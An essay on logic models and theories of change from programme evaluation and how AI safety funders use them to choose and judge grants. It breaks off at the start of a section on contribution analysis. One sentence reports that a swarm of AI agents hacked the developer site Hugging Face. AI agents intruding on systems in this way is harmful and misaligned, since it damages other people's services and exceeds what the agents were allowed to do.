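# Logic models from programme evaluation in AI safety grantmaking

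## What a logic model is and how it differs from a theory of change

A logic model is a diagram or table that links what a programme uses and does to the changes its planners hope for, in a chain of if-then steps. Charities, government agencies and foundations use logic models to plan programmes, apply for money and decide what to measure afterwards. The tool belongs to programme evaluation, the systematic study of whether and how programmes work, and developed around foreign aid, health care and social services. Foundations that fund AI safety (research, training and policy work meant to reduce harm from AI) have a similar need for it, since they pay now for changes that may be years away. Few of them publish a full logic model. They more often publish a theory of change, which is an account of why each step should lead to the next and what conditions that depends on. People often confuse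 the two, partly because of how the standard texts present them.

### The five components

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation, a private American grantmaker, wrote its *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) largely for the organisations it funds. The guide breaks a programme into five components. Inputs, also called resources, are the money, people, organisations and community support that a programme can draw on. Activities are what the programme does with them. Outputs are the direct products of the activities, usually expressed in numbers, such as classes taught, hours of service or leaflets handed out. Outcomes are specific changes in the knowledge, skills, attitudes, behaviour or circumstances of the people the programme serves. Impact is change in whole organisations, communities or systems. Kellogg groups inputs and activities as "planned work" and outputs, outcomes and impact as "intended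 results".

Short-term outcomes should arrive within 1 to 3 years, long-term outcomes within 4 to 6, and impact within about 7 to 10. The foundation gives no basis for these figures, which look like rules of thumb from community programmes. It admits that impact on this timescale often comes after the grant has ended, when there may be no money left to check for it.

A logic model reads from left to right as a series of if-then statements. If the programme has the resources, it can carry out its activities. If it carries them out, it will hopefully deliver the products or services it planned. If it does so to the extent it intended, participants will benefit. If they benefit, organisations, communities or systems might change. Kellogg hedges the steps immediately before and after the participants' benefit but says participants "will benefit in certain ways", even though that step most deserves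 a hedge.

### The Mytown clinic

The foundation's worked example is set in an invented town called Mytown. Local plants have closed, and growing numbers of uninsured people, especially men aged 40 to 55, go to Memorial Hospital's emergency room for care. Relying on the emergency room is expensive for the hospital and serves patients poorly, so the town wants to open a free clinic.

Kellogg has planners start with results, at the right-hand end of the model. Grant applicants usually know what they want to do, and some later report their activities as though they were results. Beverly Anderson Parsons, an evaluator who worked with the foundation, has the motto "plan backward, implement forward". She switched to settling outcomes first because she found that people then think of much more effective activities.

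Mytown's planners write down outcomes first. Within three years they want a signed agreement for free clinic space at the local technical college, more annual check-ups and follow-up visits, and patients who understand the value of having a regular place to go for care. By about year five they want the clinic to be that place for 500 uninsured people, with 300 medical volunteers serving regularly, and uninsured emergency care to have fallen by 25 per cent since the clinic opened. The longer-term impact they hope for is 900 patients a year and an endowment that covers 35 per cent of operating funds.

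The outputs come next. They are the number of patients the emergency room refers to the clinic each year, the number who enrol, the visits they make, the volunteers who serve and the flyers sent out. Kellogg strictly separates outputs from outcomes. Meetings held and patients enrolled are outputs because they show only that the programme is running, and a patient who sees a doctor at the clinic may still go to the emergency room later that week.

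Only then do the planners list activities. They will hire a director, visit a free clinic in another town and copy its procedures, recruit and train volunteers, find a building, run a publicity campaign and write an evaluation plan. Last come the inputs, which include a board of directors, charitable tax status, equipment down to ten thermometers, and $150,000 for the first year. Here is one strand of the finished model, in reading order:

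| Component | Mytown entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | $150,000 for the first year; a donated building |
| Activities | Recruit and train medical volunteers |
| Outputs | Number of patient visits a year |
| Short-term outcomes (1–3 years) | More scheduled check-ups and follow-up visits |
| Long-term outcomes (4–6 years) | Fewer unpaid emergencies at Memorial Hospital |
| Impact (7–10 years) | 25 per cent fewer uninsured emergency visits a year; 900 patients served a year |

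The 25 per cent is a five-year outcome in the exercise, but the foundation's finished table lists it under impact, seven to ten years out. More oddly, the table also lists the 900 patients under impact, though a count of people served is an output by Kellogg's own definition. These are probably slips, but a charity that wanted to pass off a patient count as evidence of impact could cite the standard textbook.

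### Where the tool came from

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) hired a consulting firm, Practical Concepts Incorporated, to examine how it evaluated its projects. The firm reports in *The Logical Framework* (1979) that it found vague objectives, managers who would not answer for results they couldn't control, and evaluators who relied on their own ideas of what was good. It proposed the logical framework, or logframe, a four-by-four table that runs from inputs through outputs to a "purpose" and a wider "goal", with a column for the assumptions at each level. USAID used it in 30 country programmes in 1970 and 1971. The phrase "logic model" came later. University of Wisconsin Extension's *Background Information on Logic Models* traces it to a 1979 book by the evaluator Joseph Wholey. Wholey and Kellogg's Ricardo Millett both served on the task force for *Measuring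 Program Outcomes* (1996), a manual from United Way of America, the national body for local charity funds. *Measuring outcomes of United Way-funded programs* (Hendricks, Plantz and Pritchard, 2008) estimates that about 450 local United Ways went on to encourage some 19,000 agencies to measure outcomes. Kellogg introduced its own version with an evaluation handbook in 1998, and the guide grew out of that.

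### What a theory of change adds

The logframe has a column for assumptions, which Kellogg's basic five-column table lacks. Much of what people now call a theory of change amounts to restoring that column in more detail.

In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss argued that every social programme rests on a theory of how and why it will work, whether or not the staff have spelled it out. Her example is job training for disadvantaged young people. A logic model would go from classes to skills to jobs. Weiss broke the same programme into fifteen small assumptions, including that young people hear about the training, sign up, keep attending, learn what the trainers teach and then look for work; that jobs with adequate pay exist in the trades they learned; and that employers hire them and they stay. All of these rest on a larger assumption that young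 people are out of work because they lack skills and good habits, so even excellent training won't do much if the real problem is a shortage of jobs.

A programme with this many steps loses people along the way. If nine in ten got past each of the fifteen steps, only about one in five would reach the end, since 0.9 to the fifteenth power is 0.21. Those numbers are only illustrative, but the real results Weiss reported were also modest. In the best cases, she wrote, job training raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent compared with people who did not take part. One San Diego welfare-to-work programme won praise as a great success because about 6 per cent more of its participants than of a control group were in work after two years. Some of that gap had closed by year five. An evaluator with only the employment figures can tell that the effect was small, but has to have followed the steps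 to see where people dropped out.

*Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, written by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for federal evaluators, describes the logic model as the boxes in a diagram and the theory of change as the explanation of what should happen in the arrows between them. For each arrow, it asks for the assumptions (events or conditions that must occur for the link to work), the risks (outside influences that may block it) and, in some cases, the mechanism (the causal process that produces the result). It also asks for external factors, such as the state of the economy, and any evidence that supports the explanation.

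Mytown shows why the arrows are worth the effort. Kellogg's planners give reasons for their optimism in a separate template. They cite a volunteer clinic in Anothertown, also invented, that cut emergency visits by 25 per cent in 1997, which is presumably where Mytown's target comes from. They also note that Mytown's Medical Society encourages its 400 members to volunteer 20 hours a year. But the model calls for 300 medical volunteers, so unless nurses and pharmacists make up much of that number, three in four of the society's members would have to volunteer regularly.

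The patients the planners have in mind include middle-aged men with "coronary emergencies". Someone having a heart attack belongs in the emergency room, so the clinic can help him only by treating his blood pressure early enough to prevent the attack. That could take years to show up in the hospital's figures, whereas patients with minor complaints could switch to the clinic the week it opens. "Clinic visits lead to fewer emergencies" therefore covers both a slow process and a fast one. The five boxes are the same for both, even though the two processes call for different patients and different follow-up.

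Clark and Anderson (2004), in *Theories of Change and Logic Models*, a talk to American evaluators, say that a logic model describes a programme, while a theory of change explains how it is expected to work. In their example, a logic model lists an after-school programme as an activity and better reading scores as an outcome. The theory adds that scores won't rise unless pupils attend at least three days a week for at least 60 days and the curriculum builds a love of reading. These thresholds are useful because a teacher who knows the theory and sees pupils coming only once a week can tell in the first month that something is wrong. Clark and Anderson recommend that organisations work out the theory first, then condense it into a logic model for people who need to grasp it at a glance.

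Many practitioners ignore the distinction. Kellogg notes that evaluators often use "logic model" and "program theory" interchangeably, and one of its three types of logic model is a theory type, which explains why the planners expect success. It recommends this type for planning and design, the outcomes type for evaluation, and the activities type for day-to-day management. It also devotes a chapter to the "theory-of-change logic model". The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* treats program theory, logic model and theory of change as different names for much the same thing. USAID's *Developing a Project Logic Model (and its Associated Theory of Change)* (2017) is closer to the Canadian view and calls the logic model a snapshot of a fuller theory. Clark and Anderson complained that funders' confusion about the terms was hurting grant applicants. The Canadian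 usage seems better, because an applicant can fill in all five boxes of a logic model perfectly and still give a funder no reason to believe that one box leads to the next.

### When the results don't come

The arrows in a logic model matter most when a programme falls short. Evaluators at the World Bank distinguish implementation failure, where the programme did not deliver its outputs, from theory failure, where it delivered them but they made no difference. A programme can have both problems.

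Suppose Mytown's uninsured emergency visits haven't changed after five years. If the clinic found a dozen volunteers, opened one evening a week and saw 60 patients, nobody has really tried the idea yet, and it makes sense to find out why more doctors didn't volunteer. If the clinic saw 900 patients a year and emergency visits still didn't change, the idea itself is in doubt. Perhaps the clinic's patients are people who used to go without care, while the men with chest pain never came, and more volunteers would not fix that. A funder needs the output counts to tell these situations apart, even though Kellogg warns against mistaking outputs for results.

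The distinction also affects who should be held responsible. Practical Concepts Incorporated held the project manager responsible for outputs, and a manager who failed to produce them had to show why. The step from outputs to purpose was too uncertain for that standard, so the manager only had to do what a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose. On this view, responsibility for a theory failure lies with whoever judged that a clinic would solve the problem, including the funder, and not with the clinic's director.

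Neither label covers outcomes that change for reasons outside the programme. Mytown's Chamber of Commerce expects a 35 per cent increase over five years in the number of small businesses that cannot afford health insurance for their staff. Emergency visits could therefore stay flat, or even rise, while the clinic works as planned, because without it they would have risen further. Conversely, Kellogg asks how the clinic would show that a fall in emergency visits did not come from uninsured people leaving town or local employers suddenly offering insurance. Judging the clinic in either case requires considering the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. The foundation doesn't expect proof of this in a real community, only a reasonable case that the programme contributed. Contribution analysis has the same aim, and tests each link in a theory of change against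 evidence and rival explanations.

### The objection from linearity

The main complaint about logic models is that programmes don't proceed linearly. Cornell Policy Review's *Illogical Framework* reports the view of Norman Uphoff of Cornell University that development is chaotic and that linear planning doesn't account for this. The University of Warwick's *Logical Framework (Logframe)* quotes a 2012 document from USAID, the agency that commissioned the logframe, criticising rigid, top-down logframes that miss the "messy realities" of the work.

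Even the simple Mytown example contains a loop. Kellogg suggests that the clinic use the money it saves Memorial Hospital as an argument for more funding and volunteers from the hospital. The outcome then becomes an input, which a table that runs from left to right can't show. Loops can also do harm. A popular clinic might develop long queues that send its patients back to the emergency room. The clinic also depends on a hospital, a medical society, a college and several donors, any of which could change its mind. Weiss thought it almost impossible to write down a plausible full set of assumptions in advance for real community initiatives, where residents and agencies decide what to do as they go along, so she settled for testing a few central ones.

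Kellogg says that a logic model "does not have to be linear". Planners can draw a concept map if that suits the programme better, and they should treat whatever they draw as a working draft to revise as the programme develops. For the most complex problems, where people can make out cause and effect only in retrospect, USAID advises teams to define the high-level outcomes, leave the lower ones open, write down what they are unsure of, and plan from the start to adapt. It also sees value in linear diagrams, which may be too simple but which anyone can follow at first glance.

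That answers the objection in principle, but in practice a funder who hands out a five-column form will get five completed columns back. Rogers, in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, looked at the field ten years after a 1997 chapter by Weiss and found that program theory was commonplace but often used simplistically. Allowing revisions also creates a problem, because a programme that can redraw its model whenever results come in can always claim success. Weiss had a related worry about theories so loose that no finding would clearly count against them. Keeping dated versions, with a reason for each change, would be a simple safeguard. If Mytown moves its 25 per cent target from year five to year ten, as Kellogg's table in effect does, its funders should be able to tell whether it did so before or after the year-five figures came in.

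## How AI safety funders use theories of change to choose grants

Several AI safety funders ask applicants for a theory of change, but it is hard to find out how they use it. Their published criteria are short and apply to a small share of the money, and staff decide how to weigh them.

### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Its money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field by one of its smaller funders, projects that Coefficient will give about $1 billion in 2026. It puts the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million, Longview Philanthropy (which mainly advises wealthy donors) at $200 million, and Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation at $100 million each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes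 money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and now also from Moskovitz, is next at $64 million.

Including the smaller funders, Manifund's list adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. The total is approximate because many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and the OpenAI Foundation still hadn't published a list of its AI grants by November. Funding has still grown. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

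*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would give around $40 billion annually across all causes.

Most of this money isn't open to general applications. The funders on Manifund's list that take them together expect to give about $140 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total. Coefficient runs a few open calls, including one for founders of new organisations, but finds most of its grants through its own research.

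### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance set out six criteria. The first was the theory of change, meaning whether the project had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justified the activities. The others were the applicant's track record, judgement under uncertainty, awareness of how the project might fail or do harm, the budget, and the size of the grant. Coefficient usually preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants began with a form meant to take an hour, which staff read mainly for the first three criteria. Staff weighed everything "holistically" and did not plan to give feedback on most of these forms.

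These criteria cover the inputs and activities in the results chain in some detail and name the impact, but they cover little of what should happen in between. For research projects, Coefficient also looked for a specific audience and suggested checking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for policy or strategy. That test is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether a ministry affected by the findings would read them.

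The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it would spend more staff time finding critical gaps itself and would probably open other governance calls later. One of its recruitment posts, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, adds that many of these gaps had not attracted good applications. An applicant in late 2026 can therefore use the six criteria as a guide to what Coefficient values, but has no open AI governance call to apply to.

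The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017, scored each application from -5 to +5, with zero meaning no impact. One of its managers described the process in *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* One manager investigated and scored the application, others could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average cleared a threshold. The manager who described the process thought the scores gave much of the value of a forecast, since the fund could later check whether grants its managers had disagreed on did better than grants they had agreed on.

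The score is a useful check, but it is much weaker than a forecast. If a manager predicts that a committee will hold a hearing by June, the prediction can turn out to be wrong, but nothing that happens in June can show that a score of 3 should have been a 2. The score also leaves out the middle of the causal chain. Two managers might both give a 3, one because the applicant is talented and the other because a regulator has asked for the work.

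The fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* calls its track record "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", which is why the managers didn't hand the name to a new team. Most of the remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators rank projects and funders decide how much weight to give each evaluator. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest, and it promises quarterly public reports. The score may still be in use elsewhere. In 2025, AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* described the same scale, with a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3. That fund's first criterion was also a clear theory of change, though it would accept a vaguer one if the project looked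 good enough.

Longview Philanthropy covers more of the chain. Its *Grantmaking* describes a process in which investigators ask what the grant's biggest effects will be, which premises the case for it depends on, what would happen without the money and why the grant might fail. At least two staff members must consider the opportunity exceptional. Donors then receive a report with the path to impact, the best case against the grant, a monitoring plan, and quantitative predictions of key outcomes with probabilities. The report amounts to most of a theory of change, but Longview writes it for donors, after the applicant's part is over.

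The MacArthur Foundation, a large American foundation more concerned with public accountability than with catastrophe, publishes the outcomes it wants. Its *Technology in the Public Interest* lists four: shared practices for evaluating and auditing AI, laws and standards that protect the public interest, stronger expert networks in fields such as health care, and more research and journalism on AI's effects. The last is closer to an output, since an article may change nothing. None has a numerical target or a deadline, so it's hard to see what result would count as failure. Still, an organisation can tell from the list what MacArthur is trying to achieve, which it couldn't tell from a score.

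| Funder | What it has made public | Part of the chain | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Six criteria, weighed by judgement | Inputs, activities and impact; some outputs | Call closed in January |
| Long-Term Future Fund | One score from -5 to +5 | Impact only | Fund closed in August |
| Longview Philanthropy | Its investigation questions; predictions go to donors | Activities through to outcomes, with assumptions and the counterfactual | In use in April |
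| MacArthur Foundation | Four expected outcomes | Outcomes | Current, but closed to unsolicited proposals |

### The missing middle

A paper lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it leads someone to act differently. AI governance funders call these hoped-for changes "intermediate goals", which would be outcomes in a logic model.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) describes a case from nuclear policy in which every link from grant to outcome is visible. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. The task force produced a report on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for its authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. That year the senators introduced a law to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme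 had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The grant's share of the credit is less clear, because the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme before the briefing.

Open Philanthropy could not draw a chain like that for AI. It didn't know whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. It was just as unsure whether faster AI progress would be good or bad. It used the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether achieving a goal would help or harm, which adds to the usual doubt about whether anyone can achieve it.

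Its worked example shows how much that doubt can reduce a grant's expected benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant instead has a 40 per cent chance of the same benefit, a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40 per cent chance of doing nothing, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. If the chance of harm rose to 40 per cent, the expected benefit would be zero. A funder that makes grants with a low chance of success can tolerate many that do nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

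Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals at the time. It funded research that might identify some, work towards a few goals it had come to trust (such as better methods for gaining confidence in advanced AI systems), and training for people who could act once the goals became clearer. Building up people and institutions is reasonable when a funder doesn't know what to aim for, but it delays the outcomes.

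Even in hindsight, it isn't always clear whether a grant did more good than harm. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a long argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped the company speed up AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, and records of what OpenAI did with the money can't resolve that.

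Open Philanthropy later commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it had reason to think knew the field, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals, which it defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. It shares a summary of the results only on request, which limits the survey's use in settling public disagreements.

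Funders have become more specific since then. In its call, Coefficient Giving named six subject areas, with examples such as outside audits, incident reporting and "if-then commitments", where a company promises certain precautions once its models reach certain abilities. But it said the government policies it had in mind typically needed more development and debate, so the call was still closer to a research agenda than a list of outcomes. Tallinn's priorities are more definite, and according to Manifund they include certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches.

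The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at security risks that arise before they release a model. With a prize for an outcome, the funder doesn't need to judge anyone's plan for achieving it, but does need to be right that inspections are a good thing. In 2026 the fund's organisers also set up a panel of nine outside organisations and asked it for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. Uncertainty about whether a grant will do more good than harm is evidently still a practical problem.

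### The argument over scoring rubrics

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for AI safety laws. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic all declined to fund it, and by June 2025 it had run out of money and stopped work. That month he published an argument that AI safety funders should adopt written scoring rubrics. He had an obvious grievance, but the argument doesn't depend on whether his group deserved the money.

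A funder of malaria programmes can watch malaria rates and learn which grants worked. Grantmakers in AI governance can't improve by trial and error in this way, because results in their field are long-term, speculative and close to all-or-nothing. Either a catastrophe happens or it doesn't, and by the time anyone knows, it may be too late to fund something else. Green-Lowe therefore concluded that grantmakers should write down the proxies they are using, give each a weight and score every application against them.

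He had run such a system for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had pledged, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and everyone could see the results. He thought funders should be free to overrule the total if they wrote down why.

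By contrast, when Open Philanthropy refused to fund Green-Lowe's group, it told him that the group's counterfactual impact did not meet its standard for lobbying organisations and that it had doubts about the group's political skills. It gave no scores and didn't say what the standard was. Green-Lowe wanted to know how many bills a group with $2 million should have helped to edit, and how many meetings it should have held with congressional officials. He wrote that he might have turned the work down if he had known in 2023 what funders expected.

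One grantmaker replied that groups would game any target they were given. If funders counted meetings with Congress, lobbyists would book hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Green-Lowe answered that a rubric can also score the quality of meetings, and that restaurant inspectors use published checklists without ruining food safety. He thought that gaming a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant usually wouldn't be worth the effort.

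In his examples, what gets measured is close to the goal. A clean kitchen is most of what a food inspector wants, and a person asleep in a decent bed is most of what a shelter is for. AI safety is harder because a meeting with a congressional aide is several uncertain steps away from a safer world, so a group could score well on real, high-quality meetings and still achieve nothing. A million dollars can also cover most of a small charity's payroll, which seems like enough reason to game a form. But the grantmaker's objection applies to informal judgement too, because applicants who can't see a rubric study the funder's past grants and learn to imitate them.

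Another reply was that the estimates aren't reliable enough. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 per cent would avert 100 micro-dooms. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses. Green-Lowe thought even a rough order-of-magnitude estimate was better than none. If grantmakers couldn't produce even that, he argued, they didn't know enough to choose between projects and should fund every plausible one in the most effective category, which he took to be advocacy.

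That last step fails because someone who can't estimate a single lobbying group's effect within a factor of ten can't reliably rank lobbying as a whole above research. Uncertainty about whether the effect is positive or negative makes the problem worse. The manager's reply is a sound argument against micro-dooms, but a rubric doesn't need them. A funder can score whether an applicant has named the official who would use a paper, without estimating the paper's effect on human survival.

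The third reply came from another of the fund's managers, who said that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles and doubted that any functioning fund had formal criteria. The manager was wrong about formal criteria, because federal law required Green-Lowe's homelessness rubrics. Campos and Schiff also note that government agencies and private foundations increasingly demand logic models and evaluation plans. Wanting a range of principles is a fair reason not to impose one rubric on every grantmaker. Green-Lowe answered that each could publish their own, which seems right and would show applicants where the managers differ.

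Green-Lowe also made the funders look less systematic than they were. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reports that Open Philanthropy staff often attached probabilities to a grant's milestones, and the organisation's internal guidance had them ask how a grant might have no impact. Applicants rarely saw any of this. At the Cooperative AI Foundation, a smaller funder, the strongest applicants receive reviewers' comments before the decision and can revise their proposals, according to *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*.

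The bigger difficulty is that Green-Lowe's premise counts against his remedy. If nobody can observe which AI governance grants worked, nobody can check whether a meeting deserves 2 points or 8. In homelessness services the points measured things that mattered in themselves, but here the weights would be the grantmakers' existing hunches expressed as numbers. Whether or not a rubric would pick better grants, there are good reasons to publish one, since it could make decisions more consistent, expose the hunches to criticism and save applicants from guessing.

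Practice has moved the other way. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs sign-off from only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The complaint about secrecy also persists. *We're building grantmaking AI public funding infrastructure*, a 2026 proposal for shared records on applicants, says that experienced grantmakers share what they really think only in private conversations.

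### When the deadline comes before the impact

Coefficient is in a hurry because very capable AI may arrive before its grants achieve their impact. On the Kellogg Foundation's time bands, a grant made in 2026 should show short-term outcomes between 2027 and 2029 and impact between 2033 and 2036. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives its writers' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably exist in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

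A funder who accepts that forecast has to choose outcomes that can arrive within about a year, such as a company adopting a safety test before its next release or a regulator starting to use powers it already has. A recent example is Redwood Research, a technical safety group that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Smith reports that OpenAI brought it in eight months later, in July 2026, to help analyse how a swarm of AI agents had hacked the developer site Hugging Face. However, Redwood already had the expertise, and OpenAI might have asked for its help without the grant.

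Funders also have to change how they review grants. Coefficient usually made a first grant for one or two years and renewed it once there was evidence of success. On this forecast, the most important decisions may already have been made by the time a two-year grant made now ends in late 2028. Faster approval helps, but it leaves less time to work out whether a goal is harmful. By Open Philanthropy's calculation, a 20 per cent chance of harm halves the value of a grant, however quickly it is approved.

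Funders who don't accept the forecast can keep the longer chain and fund work that matures slowly, such as legal scholarship or building new institutions. But they shouldn't rely too heavily on Kellogg's rough dates. A policy proposal written around the AI systems of 2026 could be obsolete long before 2033, even if progress is much slower than the AI Futures Project expects.

Coefficient Giving is hedging against uncertainty about when AI will transform society. One of its teams plans specifically for this to happen within the next few years, while the others plan for a range of dates. In 2026 it also recommended a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and that grant will run well past 2027.

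AI timelines matter most for training grants. Suppose a fellowship places young graduates in government. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, the fellows will still be junior aides when governments face the largest decisions. If it takes until 2040, some of them may be running the agencies. The two cases call for different grants, so an applicant's theory of change should state the date by which it needs to achieve its outcomes. No funder asks for this date in the published criteria described here.

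## How to tell whether an AI governance grant worked

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, wrote in August 2026 about a grantee that reported its project as a success because it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, the grantee said that only 20 per cent of them had taken effect, even partly. Four out of 20 might be a very good result, but the grantee hadn't volunteered the figure and the donor hadn't asked for it, so nobody had said beforehand what a good result would be.

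Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 major donors who earn to give (take well-paid jobs in order to donate) could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies. A sample of 22 is too small to show much about donors in general, and the work may be achieving more than these donors can see. Still, people inside the companies should be among the first to notice if a new law changed how their employer behaved.

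### Agreeing on the indicators first

Lewars wants donors to settle what counts as success before they pay. The donor and the grantee would agree in writing on a handful of indicators, the grantee would assign a probability to each, and they would score the list once a year, including any failures. The indicators should be outcomes, such as a bill passing, rather than counts of meetings.

His example is a plan that his firm, Ultra Philanthropy, worked out with a climate advocacy group in 2025. The group gave itself a 25 per cent chance of protecting funding for a government loan programme for energy projects, a 60 per cent chance of keeping tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, and a 65 per cent chance of getting a bipartisan permitting bill through the current Congress. It put the chances for a bill on measuring industrial emissions at 20 per cent in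 the House and 30 per cent in the Senate.

The probabilities make it harder to mislead a donor. Fundraisers like to list impressive milestones, but if the staff who do the work give one a 15 per cent chance, the donor can see that they don't expect to reach it. A list where every milestone has a 95 per cent chance suggests that the group has chosen easy targets.

Even this plan has gaps. One fallback target is "groundwork laid" for a later permitting bill, which two honest people could easily score differently. The emissions bill must pass both chambers to become law, but the plan gives a separate probability for each chamber, so the chance of it becoming law could be anywhere between zero and 20 per cent.

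Lewars also wants donors to look at calibration, meaning whether things a group calls 60 per cent likely happen about 60 per cent of the time. A handful of indicators is too few to show this. Suppose a group gives five unrelated targets a 60 per cent chance each, when the true chance is only 40 per cent. It will still hit three or more of them about 32 per cent of the time, and so look well calibrated or even underconfident. Reliably distinguishing a true chance of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent would take roughly 40 targets, and more if they all depend on the same election. A funder with a large portfolio could pool the forecasts of many grantees, but that would mostly show how well calibrated they are on average.

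Lewars sells this kind of help and recommends that most donors giving over $1 million a year hire a consultant or an advisory firm. He says a plan should take a grantee about half a day. Someone who had done such reporting inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes very time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own list. Lewars answered that scoring the climate plan would take less than ten minutes and that funders should share indicators. He is probably right about the scoring, but collecting evidence would take longer for an outcome less visible than a vote in Congress. The basic method is simple enough to try without a consultant, though it raises the same worry about gaming as scoring rubrics do.

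### What a passed law says about the grant

A scored indicator shows that something happened, but not whether the grant caused it. A bill, for example, can pass for unrelated reasons. In an invented example, a funder pays a think tank to write a report proposing a law that would make AI developers accept outside security inspections. The middle column below gives the funder's guess at the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did. The right-hand column gives the chance that the grant ends in less harm once that step is confirmed.

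| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of final success once confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank delivers the report | 0.9 | 4% |
| Proposal becomes law | 0.2 | 20% |
| Developers comply in substance | 0.5 | 40% |
| Compliance reduces the harm | 0.4 | 100% |

Before the grant starts, the chance that all four steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 3.6 per cent. A grant report that confirms delivery raises it only to 4 per cent, because the think tank was already very likely to finish. Confirming enactment raises it to 20 per cent. A funder with limited time should therefore check the doubtful steps, even though the report is easier to check.

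All of this assumes that the grant works only through this one law. The report might also persuade a company directly or give officials in another country an idea, and those effects would need their own estimates.

The calculation so far also leaves out the counterfactual. Suppose the law had a 15 per cent chance of passing without the grant, since other groups want it too. The chance of success without the grant is then 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 3 per cent, and the grant adds only 0.6 percentage points. That figure applies if the proposal has no chance of passing when the report never arrives, perhaps because its sponsor was waiting for the report. If the proposal would still have a 15 per cent chance in that case, the grant adds 0.9 points.

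If the report comes out and the law passes, these numbers imply that the report raised the chance of passage from 15 to 20 per cent. Provided the report never hurts the proposal's chances, three out of four such laws would have passed without it. The law's passage is therefore weak evidence that the grant worked, though the funder will be tempted to claim credit for it.

The 15 per cent figure is the weak point. If it had been 10 per cent, the grant would have added 1.6 points instead of 0.6, and nobody can reliably tell a 10 per cent chance from a 15 per cent chance for a single bill. As Green-Lowe understood it, at least one major donor judged his lobbying group by estimating how much good its laws would do and how close they had come to passing. But a bill can come close because of other people's work, so that method still requires guessing what would have happened without the group.

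### Testing the contribution

Contribution analysis is a way to examine whether a grant contributed to an outcome when nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed it around 2000 for government programmes that couldn't be tested by experiment, and later set it out in six steps.

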